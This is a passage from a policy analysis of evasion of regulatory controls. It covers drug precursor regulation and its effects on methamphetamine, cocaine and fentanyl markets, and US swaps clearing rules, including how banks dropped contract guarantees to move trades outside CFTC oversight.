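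The timing makes these figures hard to interpret. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) note in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* that Colombian traffickers assassinated the country's leading presidential candidate in August 1989, and that the Colombian and American governments then attacked cocaine production and shipping. In September, President Bush renewed the American war on drugs, and domestic drug arrests and seizures rose to record levels.

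National emergency-department mentions of methamphetamine fell by 40% in the following year, but mentions of other drugs fell by 25%. Cocaine and heroin are poor comparisons because the act also restricted the chemicals used to make them. Marijuana is a better comparison because it needs no such chemicals, and its mentions fell by about a third, so something besides the act was clearly reducing emergency visits. However, a team including James Cunningham, who led twelve of the main studies in this field, found no matching change in marijuana arrests or the marijuana market. The act probably reduced supply, but by an uncertain amount.

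The act's effect on methamphetamine faded partly because it regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in processed forms. Dobkin and colleagues describe how producers turned to tablets instead. An act that took effect in 1995 restricted tablets containing only ephedrine, but not products that combined it with other medicines. A 1996 act covered those products but exempted blister packs, and a 2000 act lowered the purchase limit but kept the exemption. By then many small laboratories were using ordinary cold remedies. The gaps had moved part of the trade from wholesalers to pharmacies, where it was harder to control.

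### Closing a single supplier

The clearest disruption came from an operation against precursor suppliers in mid-1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled afterward and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people arrested by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

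Confounding is less of a problem for the 1995 intervention than for 1989. Reuter and Caulkins report that national emergency-department mentions of methamphetamine fell by 31% after the intervention, while mentions of other drugs rose by 6%. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. The evidence for the price spike is weaker, because Reuter and Caulkins saw no increase in the official price series for 1995.

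The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". This concentration made the disruption large, but it also left the authorities with little more to close once producers had found other suppliers.

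Mexico, by then the main source of American methamphetamine, had a similar success in 2007 when it closed a pharmaceutical company accused of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine. *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan, 2016) estimates from a national survey that the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35% after the closure, with a possible partial recovery only in 2013. Treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Mexico's wider ban on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine a year later had no detectable effect on American indicators, and treatment admissions in Mexico fell by only 15%.

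These closures are evidence about where to place a control, because a few companies supplied so much of the chemical that removing one affected users in another country. Since the closures were enforcement actions against particular firms, they are not direct evidence that record-keeping works.

### The sodium permanganate rule

Cocaine producers remove impurities with potassium permanganate, which the 1989 act regulated. Sodium permanganate works equally well but remained unregulated until December 2006. According to the DEA's final rule in the Federal Register (2006), the world's largest producer of potassium permanganate, an American company, had recently shifted production towards the sodium version. The company told the DEA it would welcome controls.

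The rule applied to monthly transactions of at least 55 kilograms within the United States and 500 kilograms across borders. Firms had to keep records for two years, report suspicious orders and notify the DEA in advance of imports and exports. The final rule did not require distributors to register, although Giommoni describes it as doing so. Officials therefore had no licence to withhold from distributors, and their best opportunity to stop a diversion came when they were notified of a shipment.

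The changes that followed were large for such a modest rule. Giommoni and colleagues report that cocaine prices doubled, purity fell by 35% and seizures by 22%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the number of past-year users fell by 32%, or about 1.9 million people, with no apparent recovery by 2014. The University of Florida's *Federal Law Regulating a Chemical Needed to Make Cocaine Helps Protect Mothers and Babies* (2017) reports that cocaine-related hospital stays among new mothers and infants fell almost immediately.

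The US Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* reports a sharp fall in cocaine availability after 2006, and no one seriously disputes that the market shrank. The dispute is about the cause. One of Giommoni's two objections concerns timing. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, so a shortage of chemicals in Colombia should not have raised prices in New York at once. Cunningham's team replies that producers held no stockpiles of the chemical, but this does not account for the finished cocaine already on its way. Dealers might have raised prices or diluted their stock early, but only if they knew a shortage was coming.

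Giommoni also objects that Colombia changed its drug policy in the same year. A new defence minister took office in July 2006 and gave going after laboratories and shipments priority over spraying coca fields. Between 2006 and 2009 cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%.

Kilmer (2016), in *Uncle Sam's Cocaine Nosedive*, reviews twelve possible explanations for the decline, including less sodium permanganate, manual eradication of coca, instability in Mexico and rising demand outside the United States. He reports no consensus and suggests that several causes may have reinforced one another. He notes that the purity-adjusted price had fallen by 40% between 2000 and 2006. American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s, so both the fall in price and its later rise are consistent with a loophole opening and then closing. But there is little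 direct evidence that cocaine laboratories relied on the chemical. The DEA cited Colombian seizures of only about two tonnes from 1997 to 1999, well before the surge. The American producer also knew of manufacturers in Germany and China and at least nine suppliers in other countries, any of which might have replaced it as a source.

Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test. Nearly all the world's cocaine comes from South America, so if the 2006 rule disrupted production there, prices and purity should have changed in Europe and elsewhere at about the same time. Until someone shows that they did, the rule is a promising but unproven example of a lasting effect.

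### Limits at the pharmacy counter

The evidence on retail controls is better because American states adopted them at different times. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Dobkin and colleagues compared states that had a law with those that did not yet have one, month by month, while allowing for each state's trend. This removes the effects of most nationwide events that could distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

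The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by an estimated 36%. The fall was 32% for the smallest laboratories, which could make less than two ounces at a time, and 54% for those that could make two to eight ounces. The estimated fall for larger laboratories was 22%, which could have been due to chance. These figures count only laboratories that police discovered. The true fall may have been greater, because the new logbooks sometimes led police to producers. For example, if half of all laboratories closed and police became 10% more likely to find each of the others, discoveries would fall by only 45%.

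However, the laws did not make the drug scarcer for users. The estimated change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 a gram, compared with an average price of $49. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not change significantly, nor did drug arrests.

Small laboratories did not supply enough of the methamphetamine market. The DEA estimated that domestic laboratories with capacities under 10 pounds supplied 35% of American consumption in 2004, and seizure data suggested that about 53% came across the south-western border. Dobkin and colleagues estimated that the laws cut domestic capacity by 26%. If domestic producers of all sizes had the remaining 47% of the market, the laws removed about an eighth of total supply, which importers could replace.

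Mississippi's stricter law had a similar result. The state began requiring prescriptions in July 2010, after passing the law quickly to avoid attention from pharmaceutical lobbyists. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compares Mississippi with a weighted mix of other places, mainly Kentucky, Tennessee and the District of Columbia, whose earlier figures resembled Mississippi's. (This is Scott Cunningham, not the James Cunningham of the time-series studies.) Over two years police seized 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65% fewer than the 3,500 in the comparison. The study found no effect on price, although Mississippi's price data were noisy enough to hide a small one.

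Closing small laboratories is worthwhile in itself because they burn people and contaminate homes. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker estimate that in 2005 clean-up cost $29 million nationally, and injuries and deaths from laboratory accidents cost $32 million. The total social cost of methamphetamine that year was about $23 billion. A retail limit is therefore a reasonable way to reduce fires and toxic waste, though a poor way to reduce drug use.

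### Where production went

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, explain how domestic production could become much harder without causing a shortage. They fitted an economic model to data on prices and laboratory seizures around the time of the 2004 to 2006 laws. They estimate that the laws raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190%, but that imports from Mexico offset 62 to 83% of the price increase that would otherwise have followed.

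The import share rose across the country. According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary of the study, it went from about 60% to between 75 and 85% in the areas nearest the border, and from 40% to between 60 and 75% in the areas farthest away.

The two main studies of these laws disagree on prices. According to Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimated that prices remained 30 to 35% higher near the border and 40 to 55% higher farthest from it. Dobkin and colleagues found almost no remaining increase. Freylejer and Orr's estimates depend on their model, since nobody could observe what illegal producers paid. But both studies suggest that Mexican supply replaced much of the lost American production. For the market as a whole, the cost of bypassing the laws was the extra cost of importing the drug, however expensive it became to make at home.

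The Czech Republic had a similar experience after tightening its rules in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no reduction in arrests or non-fatal poisonings. Organised and foreign groups became more involved, and producers obtained precursors from neighbouring countries with looser rules. A control on small producers can therefore shift the market to larger and more capable ones.

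Canada's results are more confusing. It introduced three wholesale rules between January 2003 and January 2004. The purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by 16 and 14 percentage points after the first two and fell by 14 points after the third. Hospital admissions in Canada rose by about a fifth after each of the last two. The researchers suggested that sophisticated producers had replaced small ones. Giommoni doubts this because three similar rules in a single year should not have had opposite effects, and because other research found growing numbers of Canadian sellers, importers and exporters. A simpler possibility is that purity was changing for other reasons and the researchers attributed each change to the nearest rule.

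Production can also move back across a border. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker report that the number of small American laboratories rose again after Mexico restricted precursor imports in 2008 and 2009. A wholesale rule prevents relocation no better than a retail one if a neighbouring country sells the same chemical freely. Trade routes can shift too. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) finds that the volume of shipments has stayed roughly the same since 2020, while their senders and intermediary countries have changed.

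Relocation makes official statistics misleading. In *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, the United Nations drugs office (UNODC) reports that global methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024. Over the same decade, reported seizures of its precursors fell by 85% and the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94%. A government that looked only at laboratories would think it was curbing production. UNODC attributes the difference to larger production sites, moves to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of a laboratory in the reports.

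### Temporary gains and continuing costs

Reuter and Caulkins argue that researchers overemphasize the size of the initial fall, when the benefit also depends on how long the fall lasts. If hospital admissions drop by half, as in 1995, and then recover steadily over 18 months, the admissions avoided equal four and a half months of normal admissions. A 32% reduction that lasted eight years, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for cocaine users after 2006, would equal about 31 months of normal use. If the permanganate rule caused even a quarter of that reduction, it achieved more by this measure than the 1995 closure did.

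Giommoni and colleagues think that the effects of cocaine and heroin controls last longer because producers of these drugs cannot easily relocate or find substitute chemicals. Methamphetamine producers can do both, and most disruptions to their trade lasted between four months and two years. Some now use newly designed chemicals that are not on any control list. Midgette and Reuter (2024) report that methamphetamine in the United States is cheaper and more potent now than in the early 1990s, despite three decades of precursor rules. The rules may still have prevented harm during those decades, but nobody knows what the market would look like without them.

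The costs of control also depend on where in the supply chain it is placed. The DEA expected the permanganate rule to affect few firms, and those firms could comply using their ordinary business records. Pharmacy limits apply to everyone who buys the restricted cold remedies, for as long as the law remains in force. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude that precursor control was probably worth its cost at first. Producers later adapted, while lawful customers could not avoid the restrictions, so the early net benefit may since have largely disappeared.

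## What the control covers: fentanyl precursors and the problem of substitutes

A control on chemicals applies only to those its legal definition covers. American officials closed the sodium permanganate loophole by adding one well-known chemical to a list. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors have used as a painkiller since 1959, and it is now the main cause of fatal overdoses in the United States. It is harder to control because illegal producers can make it, and drugs much like it, from many starting chemicals. They often have a substitute ready before a government has finished restricting the original.

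### Lists, classes and catch-alls

Lawmakers can define coverage in three ways. One is a list that names each item. In chemical law, an entry usually gives the substance's name and a registry number that most chemical companies already use in their stock records. A firm can check its products against a new entry in one to two hours, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which accompanied a proposal to rewrite EU precursor law. Lists are easy to obey and to prosecute under because there is little room to dispute what is on them. But anything missing from a list is uncontrolled, and traffickers can read the list to learn what to avoid.

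A class covers everything that shares certain features. For chemicals, these are usually a core molecule and a range of specified changes to it, so a class can cover substances nobody has made yet. A threshold, such as a limit on the compute used to train an AI model, defines a class by one numerical feature. A class can include harmless relatives of a dangerous substance and miss substitutes with a different core. Classes also take more work to apply. Firms told the Commission that checking a substance without a registry number takes 7 to 12 hours, because a chemist has to do it by hand.

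A catch-all clause covers any item if the person dealing in it knows or should suspect that it is for an illegal purpose. Traffickers can't escape it by switching chemicals, but officials have to prove the purpose. The EU has had such a clause for unlisted chemicals, and the Commission admits that it did not work. The clause allowed but did not require member states to give their authorities powers over suspicious transactions, and only a few did. Officials had trouble finding enough evidence to justify stopping an unlisted substance. At the EU's external border they could block a shipment but not seize it, so the owner could try again by another route. The Commission now wants to make the clause compulsory and give customs officers objective grounds for suspicion. Most of the authorities it surveyed supported using false information on a shipment as one of these grounds, probably because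 a false label is much easier to prove than an intention to make drugs.

Lists have had more success in Europe, but only against the chemicals they name. Since about 2010, producers of synthetic drugs have used designer precursors, which are close relatives of controlled chemicals made to get around the law. Adding one to the EU list can easily take a year, which is longer than it takes to design a replacement. The EU listed the first designer precursor of amphetamine in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. Another appeared in 2018, and producers soon moved on to a third because they expected the EU to list the second. The EU listed both in 2020, and seizures of them fell too, but by then producers were preparing the next set.

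Fast listing still has some value. Two precursors of MDMA, or ecstasy, appeared in 2013, but the EU did not list them until late 2020. Two others appeared in 2020 and 2021, and the EU listed them in 2022. By 2023, seizures of one of these had fallen by about 90% and the other had disappeared. The slower listing also worked eventually, but only after producers had had seven years of uncontrolled supply. Neither fast nor slow listing reduced total seizures of designer precursors in Europe, which rose from 41 tonnes in 2022 to 131 tonnes in 2023, when seizures of traditional precursors came to only 14 tonnes. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

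### The 1988 Convention

The international list comes from a United Nations treaty on drug trafficking, the 1988 Convention, which has 191 member states. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body of 13 experts, recommends a chemical for listing, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of governments, then votes. A listing takes effect 180 days after the UN Secretary-General notifies governments, and each government still has to apply it in its own law. INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) describes a vote on 19 March 2024 that took effect eight and a half months later, on 3 December.

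The March 2024 vote was also the first to list chemicals in groups before traffickers had used most of them. The Convention requires evidence that a chemical is used to make illegal drugs, so governments normally cannot list one until it has done some harm. The vote added 16 closely related designer precursors. According to the European Commission, nobody had ever detected most of them, and they did not meet the evidence requirement, but every member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted in favour. Listing chemicals this early therefore depends more on governments continuing to agree than on the text of the treaty.

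Group listing of this kind still covers only the chemicals it names. This makes the entries easy to check, but related chemicals that are not named remain uncontrolled. China went further in its own law in September 2024 by controlling whole families of the same chemicals, without limiting which members counted.

After the December 2024 additions, the international list had 51 chemicals. In the year to November 2024, governments told the INCB about more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals, only 18 of which were under international control. This count is of substances rather than tonnes, so it doesn't show what share of illegal production used unlisted chemicals. It does suggest that police and customs officers now spend much of their time on chemicals the treaty does not cover.

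### China's class control and the move to precursors

In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Chinese law then listed fentanyl drugs individually by name, so chemists could slightly alter the molecule to make a drug the law didn't cover. By April 2026, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) knew of 183 fentanyl-related substances with no legitimate use, and UN researchers think laboratories could make thousands.

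On 1 May 2019 China began controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by chemical structure. In March 2025 the US State Department reported that authorities had detected "almost no fentanyl or fentanyl analogues" arriving directly from China since the change. This near halt in direct shipments is probably the best result that any coverage rule for drugs has achieved. It helped that the class contained very little lawful trade, so a wide definition could do little damage to honest firms. Five approved companies made about 85 kilograms of fentanyl ingredients for medicine in 2023, according to official Chinese figures that *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu 2026) cites with a warning that nobody has verified them independently.

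American deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, kept rising, however, and reached 77,695 in the year to June 2023. Production for the American market had moved to Mexico, where criminal groups made fentanyl from precursors bought largely from China. The precursors are harder to control because, as Liu points out, they come from an industry whose trade is mostly lawful.

Governments began listing fentanyl precursors internationally in 2017. They voted to add three more in March 2022 and two in 2024, for a total of seven as of May 2026. But China, the main supplying country, did not control the three added in 2022 until September 2024, almost two and a half years after the vote. It controlled the last two in July 2025.

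Suppliers and producers also switched to unlisted chemicals. Health Canada reports that the number and range of precursors in the samples its laboratories test have grown rapidly since 2020. The State Department complained in 2025 that China had often not acted against companies selling unlisted precursors. In November 2025 China began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico, and extended the list to 16 in May 2026. Liu notes that exports to other countries do not need the same permission, so exporters could avoid the rule by shipping through a third country.

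Chinese authorities also publish warnings about chemicals they have not listed, including eight in May 2026. A warning doesn't forbid a sale, but a seller who has received one will find it harder to claim ignorance later, like a landlord who has received a letter from the FCC about a pirate station. Warnings therefore help support a catch-all, provided that someone prosecutes the sellers who ignore them.

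Even a broad class definition leaves some substitutes out. The 2019 definition did not cover nitazenes, which are strong synthetic opioids, because they have a different core structure. China has since controlled nitazenes as a separate class.

From 2014 to 2021, methamphetamine producers relied increasingly on a newer family of precursors. After some of these came under international control, producers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two-thirds of all methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024, according to UNODC. The newer family still dominates in Mexico and Europe. Governments had already controlled ephedrine for decades, so a longer list of controlled chemicals would not have prevented the return to it. Producers must have diverted it from lawful trade or smuggled it.

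### Advance notice and surveillance lists

The main international tool against diversion is PEN Online, a pre-export notification system that the INCB launched in 2006. Before a shipment of a listed chemical leaves the country, the exporting country's authorities send the details to the importing country, whose officials can check that the buyer exists and has a lawful use for the quantity ordered. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) puts the number of notices at 30,000 to 35,000 a year.

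In March 2025 this process stopped three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of the drug. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, UN News) converts this to between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. The chemical was one of the two fentanyl precursors whose international listing took effect on 3 December 2024, so the treaty's notification system would not have covered the same shipment four months earlier. This is good evidence that a listing can have practical effects quickly, although the buyers may have found another supplier afterwards.

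PEN Online works only if exporters declare their shipments and importing countries read the notices. Importing countries have viewed only about 85% of notices. The INCB also reports the suspected diversion of a tonne of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine bound from Europe to Africa, even though it had been declared through the system. Designer precursors often travel under false labels and company names, and would not normally generate a notice.

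In 2022 the INCB added PEN Online Light, a voluntary version of PEN Online for unlisted chemicals. Governments had sent about 2,400 notices through it by July 2025, less than a tenth of what the main system handles in one year. The INCB also keeps a surveillance list of unlisted chemicals that traffickers are known to use. The list's definitions include common derivatives, so it partly covers chemicals by class, and the INCB can update it without governments voting.

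Only governments can see the full surveillance list. Secrecy presumably makes it harder for traffickers to use the list to find useful chemicals, but it also keeps the information from many of the firms that receive traffickers' orders. The EU has a similar list, which national authorities share only with companies they trust. A firm that deals entirely in unlisted chemicals may never see it. In 2023, 16 EU countries received a total of 324 reports of suspicious transactions, with three countries accounting for about two-thirds. Authorities also made some 1,900 seizures that year of traditional precursors that had leaked from legal trade, so firms had evidently missed or ignored many suspicious orders.

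### Whether precursor controls reduced overdose deaths

American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024 and a provisional 37,393 in 2025. Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, suggest that deaths fell sharply from mid- or late 2023 because of a major disruption in the fentanyl trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Fentanyl purity and seizures both fell, and mentions of shortages on Reddit jumped in mid-2023. Deaths began to fall at about the same time in Canada, where criminal groups also get precursors from China. Caulkins called the parallel "really striking" because Canada's drug policy is very different and includes many supervised drug-use sites (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

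Liu told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that a supply shock was plausible but that the evidence did not settle whether China had reduced American deaths. Other possible causes of the fall in deaths include wider access to treatment and to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and changes in drug use and in the Mexican cartels. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the war on drugs, describes a rival explanation by Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal. In their view, the pandemic pushed deaths above their long-term trend, partly because the most vulnerable users died sooner than they otherwise would have. Deaths would then have fallen even if the fentanyl supply had not changed. Burke and Jalal do not rule out that a supply shock also contributed.

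The Canadian comparison makes purely American causes less likely, but it doesn't show which of these two explanations is right, because the pandemic affected both countries. Purity is better evidence, because having fewer vulnerable users would reduce deaths and perhaps seizures, but there is no obvious reason it would make dealers sell weaker fentanyl or users complain of shortages. The case for some disruption of supply is therefore fairly strong, though it is unknown how many of the avoided deaths the disruption explains.

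The case that Chinese controls caused the disruption is weaker, because most of the known measures came too late. Deaths started falling in mid-2023. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation on drugs that November, and China's next listing of fentanyl precursors took effect in September 2024. New listings may have prolonged the decline but can hardly have started it. If China started the decline, it probably did so through enforcement or informal pressure on companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration believes that the later listings have made some Chinese firms reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad and that many producers in Mexico may be struggling to get them.

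By the end of 2025 the decline had lasted about two and a half years, longer than most disruptions that earlier precursor controls caused in the methamphetamine trade. The effect of a single supply interruption would probably have worn off by then, so either the pressure on suppliers continued or other factors caused much of the decline. The Cato Institute expects producers to find precursors in other countries or switch to nitazenes, and the INCB said in February 2026 that it was too early to call the decline a sustained trend.

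### What wider coverage costs lawful trade

Governments can keep up with substitutes by listing them faster or by defining coverage more broadly. Listing is slow. The EU's drugs agency assessed nine precursors in 2025, and the resulting controls applied only from 18 September 2026, partly because industry had four months to adapt (EUDA, 2026). The European Commission estimates that an urgent procedure would save three months and that real-time reporting of seizures would reveal new chemicals 4 to 18 months sooner. If those estimates are right, most of the delay comes before anyone starts drafting a rule.

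The Commission compared two designs for wider coverage. One would define classes containing roughly 100 to 200 designer precursors, and the other 300 to 400. Producers would probably take longer to get around the larger classes, but the officials who enforce the rules were wary of them. Only 6 of 27 national authorities wanted to extend advance listing as far as possible, and 13 wanted little or no extension. Several warned that they could not enforce a ban unless it clearly identified the substances.

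The Commission estimates that checks under the smaller design would cost about 1,200 companies a one-off total of €7.7 million. This assumes an hour and a half per substance, about what firms need for a substance with a registry number. At the 7 to 12 hours they reported for substances without one, the cost would be between €36 million and €62 million. The Commission argues that checking a family of substances together is quicker than checking each one separately, and that free search software from the EU's drugs agency would help small firms. Both arguments are reasonable, but the €7.7 million estimate depends on them.

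Research is the other lawful activity at risk. Declared legal use of designer precursors in the EU came to only about 70 kilograms a year between 2018 and 2022, and one company that supplies pharmaceutical laboratories said it rarely sells more than 10 milligrams at a time. The smaller design would require researchers to notify the authorities of small amounts and get a licence only for larger ones, while the larger design would require a special licence for any amount. The Commission proposed a new regulation in December 2025, and it was still going through the legislature the following June (Bąkowski, 2026, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*).

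## The cost of staying outside: clearing houses for securities and swaps

A clearing house is a company that stands between the two sides of a financial trade and guarantees that each gets what the other promised. A large bank has no comparable substitute for one, whereas a drug producer who cannot buy from lawful chemical firms can usually find another supplier. Trading without a clearing house is often legal, but it ties up more collateral and exposes the bank to the failure of every firm it deals with. Clearing houses are therefore a good test of the fourth premise, the cost of exclusion. American lawmakers and regulators have relied on that cost twice since the 2008 financial crisis, first for swaps and then for government bonds.

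### What a clearing house does

Suppose Bank A and Bank B agree on an interest rate swap. For ten years A will pay B a fixed rate of interest on $100 million, and B will pay A a rate that moves with the market. If market rates rise, the contract becomes valuable to A, but A will lose that value if B goes bankrupt. When the banks clear the swap, the clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones. In one it takes A's side against B, and in the other it takes B's side against A, so it still owes A the payments if B goes bankrupt.

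The clearing house's two contracts cancel out as long as both banks pay. In case one doesn't, the clearing house takes a deposit from each, called initial margin, which should cover its likely loss while it closes out the failed bank's positions. It also makes the banks settle their gains and losses at least once a day, so that large debts cannot build up.

Because the clearing house is the counterparty to every trade, it can also net them. If A later agrees to an opposite swap with Bank C, both of A's contracts are with the clearing house and offset each other. If A had dealt directly with B and C, it would have two open contracts and could lose money if either bank failed.

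Only members deal with the clearing house directly, so everyone else has to go through a member. When a member fails, the clearing house auctions off its positions. Any loss comes first out of the failed member's margin and its contribution to a common default fund, then usually out of some of the clearing house's own capital, and then out of the other members' contributions to the fund. Members therefore have a financial interest in whom the clearing house admits.

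### From paper certificates to a legal duty

In the late 1960s American brokers still settled most share trades by delivering paper certificates, and trading grew faster than their clerks could handle. The New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays for much of 1968 so that firms could catch up, but by December they had failed to deliver about $4 billion of securities. The industry set up a central depository in 1973. In 1975 Congress amended the securities laws to direct the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to create a national system for clearing and settlement, and to require clearing agencies to register with it. A broker who wants to trade on an American stock exchange now has to join the system or pay a member for access.

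Swaps developed outside this system. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters investigation (Levinson, 2015), reports that in 2000 Congress barred regulators from overseeing them, and that by 2008 the face value of the derivatives on banks' books worldwide had reached $672 trillion. That year the insurer AIG nearly collapsed because of trades made by its London office, and its rescue came to $182 billion.

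The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required clearing for the types of swap that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American swaps regulator, designates as standard. The requirement took effect in stages from March 2013 and covered the most common interest rate swaps and some credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. Commercial companies that use swaps to hedge ordinary business risks can opt out.

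The CFTC put the cleared share of the swaps market at about 15% in 2007 and about 75% in 2015. Some of this growth would have happened without the law, because dealers had cleared interest rate swaps in London since 1999 and, before the law required it, had promised regulators that they would clear more. Comparing products gives another rough check on the law's effect. In mid-2016, according to the Bank for International Settlements, clearing houses were the counterparty for 75% of dealers' interest rate derivatives and 37% of their credit derivatives, but for less than 2% of their foreign exchange derivatives. The US Treasury had exempted most of these foreign exchange derivatives from the clearing requirement. But foreign exchange contracts are also mostly short, which makes clearing less useful, so not all of the gap is due to the law.

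### Why an uncleared swap costs more

A duty to clear standard swaps gives dealers a reason to write slightly unusual ones. Regulators responded by phasing in higher margin requirements for uncleared swaps than for cleared ones, starting in September 2016. Margin must cover five days of losses on a cleared swap and ten days on an uncleared one. If each day's price movement is independent of the last, the likely loss grows with the square root of time, so ten days require about 1.41 times as much margin as five.

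Losing netting usually costs a dealer more than this. Suppose a dealer has a $10 billion swap with Bank B and an opposite $8 billion swap with Bank C, and that five days' margin is 2% of face value. The rules for uncleared swaps let each pair of firms leave the first $50 million of margin uncollected.

| | Cleared | Uncleared |
|---|---|---|
| Position that needs margin | $2 billion net | $10 billion with B and $8 billion with C |
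| Margin rate | 2% | 2.83% |
| Margin before allowance | $40 million | $509 million |
| Allowance | None | $100 million |
| Margin due | $40 million | $409 million |

If the dealer pays 4% a year to fund its margin, staying outside the clearing house costs it an extra $15 million a year. This cost is the lost access, *L*, in the evader's arithmetic, and it applies even if no official ever inspects the dealer.

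The same rules have the opposite effect on a small firm. A fund with a single $1 billion swap would owe $20 million in margin if it cleared the swap. If it didn't, the margin would be calculated at $28 million, but that falls within the allowance, so the fund would owe nothing. Margin rules therefore push large dealers towards clearing, while smaller firms clear standard swaps mainly because the law requires it.

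### Footnote 563

High margin does not deter a firm that can move its trades to where the rules don't apply. Dodd-Frank covers swaps made abroad if they have a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce, or if they breach CFTC rules against evasion. In guidance issued in July 2013, the CFTC interpreted this to mean that foreign subsidiaries of American banks had to follow US swaps rules wherever they traded if the parent company guaranteed their contracts. Almost every swap contract then carried such a guarantee, so Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, expected the test to cover all of the banks' trading worldwide.

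But a guarantee is a term in a contract, and the banks could remove it. *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy* (Greenberger, 2018) describes how ISDA, the trade association that drafts the industry's standard contracts, sent its members wording for removing guarantees in August 2013 without telling the CFTC. ISDA relied on footnote 563 of the guidance. According to Levinson, the banks argued that only an explicit promise of financial support counted as a guarantee.

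The banks may have thought of dropping the guarantees before the CFTC published its final guidance. A former bank official told Reuters that the banks' lead lawyer, Edward Rosen, wondered aloud on a 2012 call what would happen if they stopped guaranteeing the contracts. Rosen said the idea came up only after the guidance was published. Either way, the banks had many chances to influence the wording, since the five largest met with the CFTC more than 300 times between 2010 and 2013.

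By mid-2014 those five banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, by one derivatives lawyer's estimate. The changes removed clients' legal claim on the parent company, and some clients objected. A hedge fund's lawyer said JP Morgan had told the fund to sign or find another bank. Yet prices hardly changed, probably because most clients assumed that a large bank would rescue its London subsidiary whatever the contract said. The bypass therefore cost the banks very little. Staying within the rules looked more expensive. Bank executives said that European trading venues were turning American banks away to avoid the CFTC, and that foreign clients were threatening to leave.

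American banks' recorded monthly trading of euro interest rate swaps with other dealers fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014. The banks were trading as much as before, but the data now counted their London affiliates as European. The drop is good evidence that trades left American jurisdiction, but much weaker evidence that they went uncleared, because large dealers already cleared many euro swaps in London. The European Union began to impose its own clearing requirement in June 2016.

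Greenberger, a former CFTC official, objects that the trades moved abroad while the risk stayed in the United States, where taxpayers might have to bail out a parent bank brought down by its subsidiary. The CFTC also found that banks were using staff in American offices to arrange and execute swaps, then assigning the contracts to foreign subsidiaries. Greenberger says this is self-evidently the kind of evasion the statute forbids, and urges state attorneys general to sue.

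The industry replied that the banks had complied with the law and the CFTC's own stated policy, and that other regulators still covered the trades. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks' operations worldwide, and the CFTC's reporting rules continued to apply. This reasonably answers the charge that nobody was watching, but general supervision does not oblige a bank to clear a particular swap. In a private memo in 2014, the banking lobby SIFMA also argued that regulators should encourage banks to remove guarantees, because removing them made foreign losses less likely to reach the United States. The 2008 crisis is evidence against this. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets onto its own books from investment funds that it had no legal duty to save.

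The CFTC closed part of the gap in 2016 by applying its margin rules for uncleared swaps to any foreign subsidiary whose results the American parent includes in its consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee. That test is much harder to escape, because a bank would have to give up control of the subsidiary rather than delete a guarantee from a contract. The same year the CFTC proposed to use the test more widely and to cover swaps arranged by American staff, but it did not finish the rule before the administration changed. In 2020 it dropped the proposal and adopted a narrower rule on registration and business conduct. It largely accepted the industry's argument about other regulators and left out subsidiaries of bank groups that the Federal Reserve supervises.

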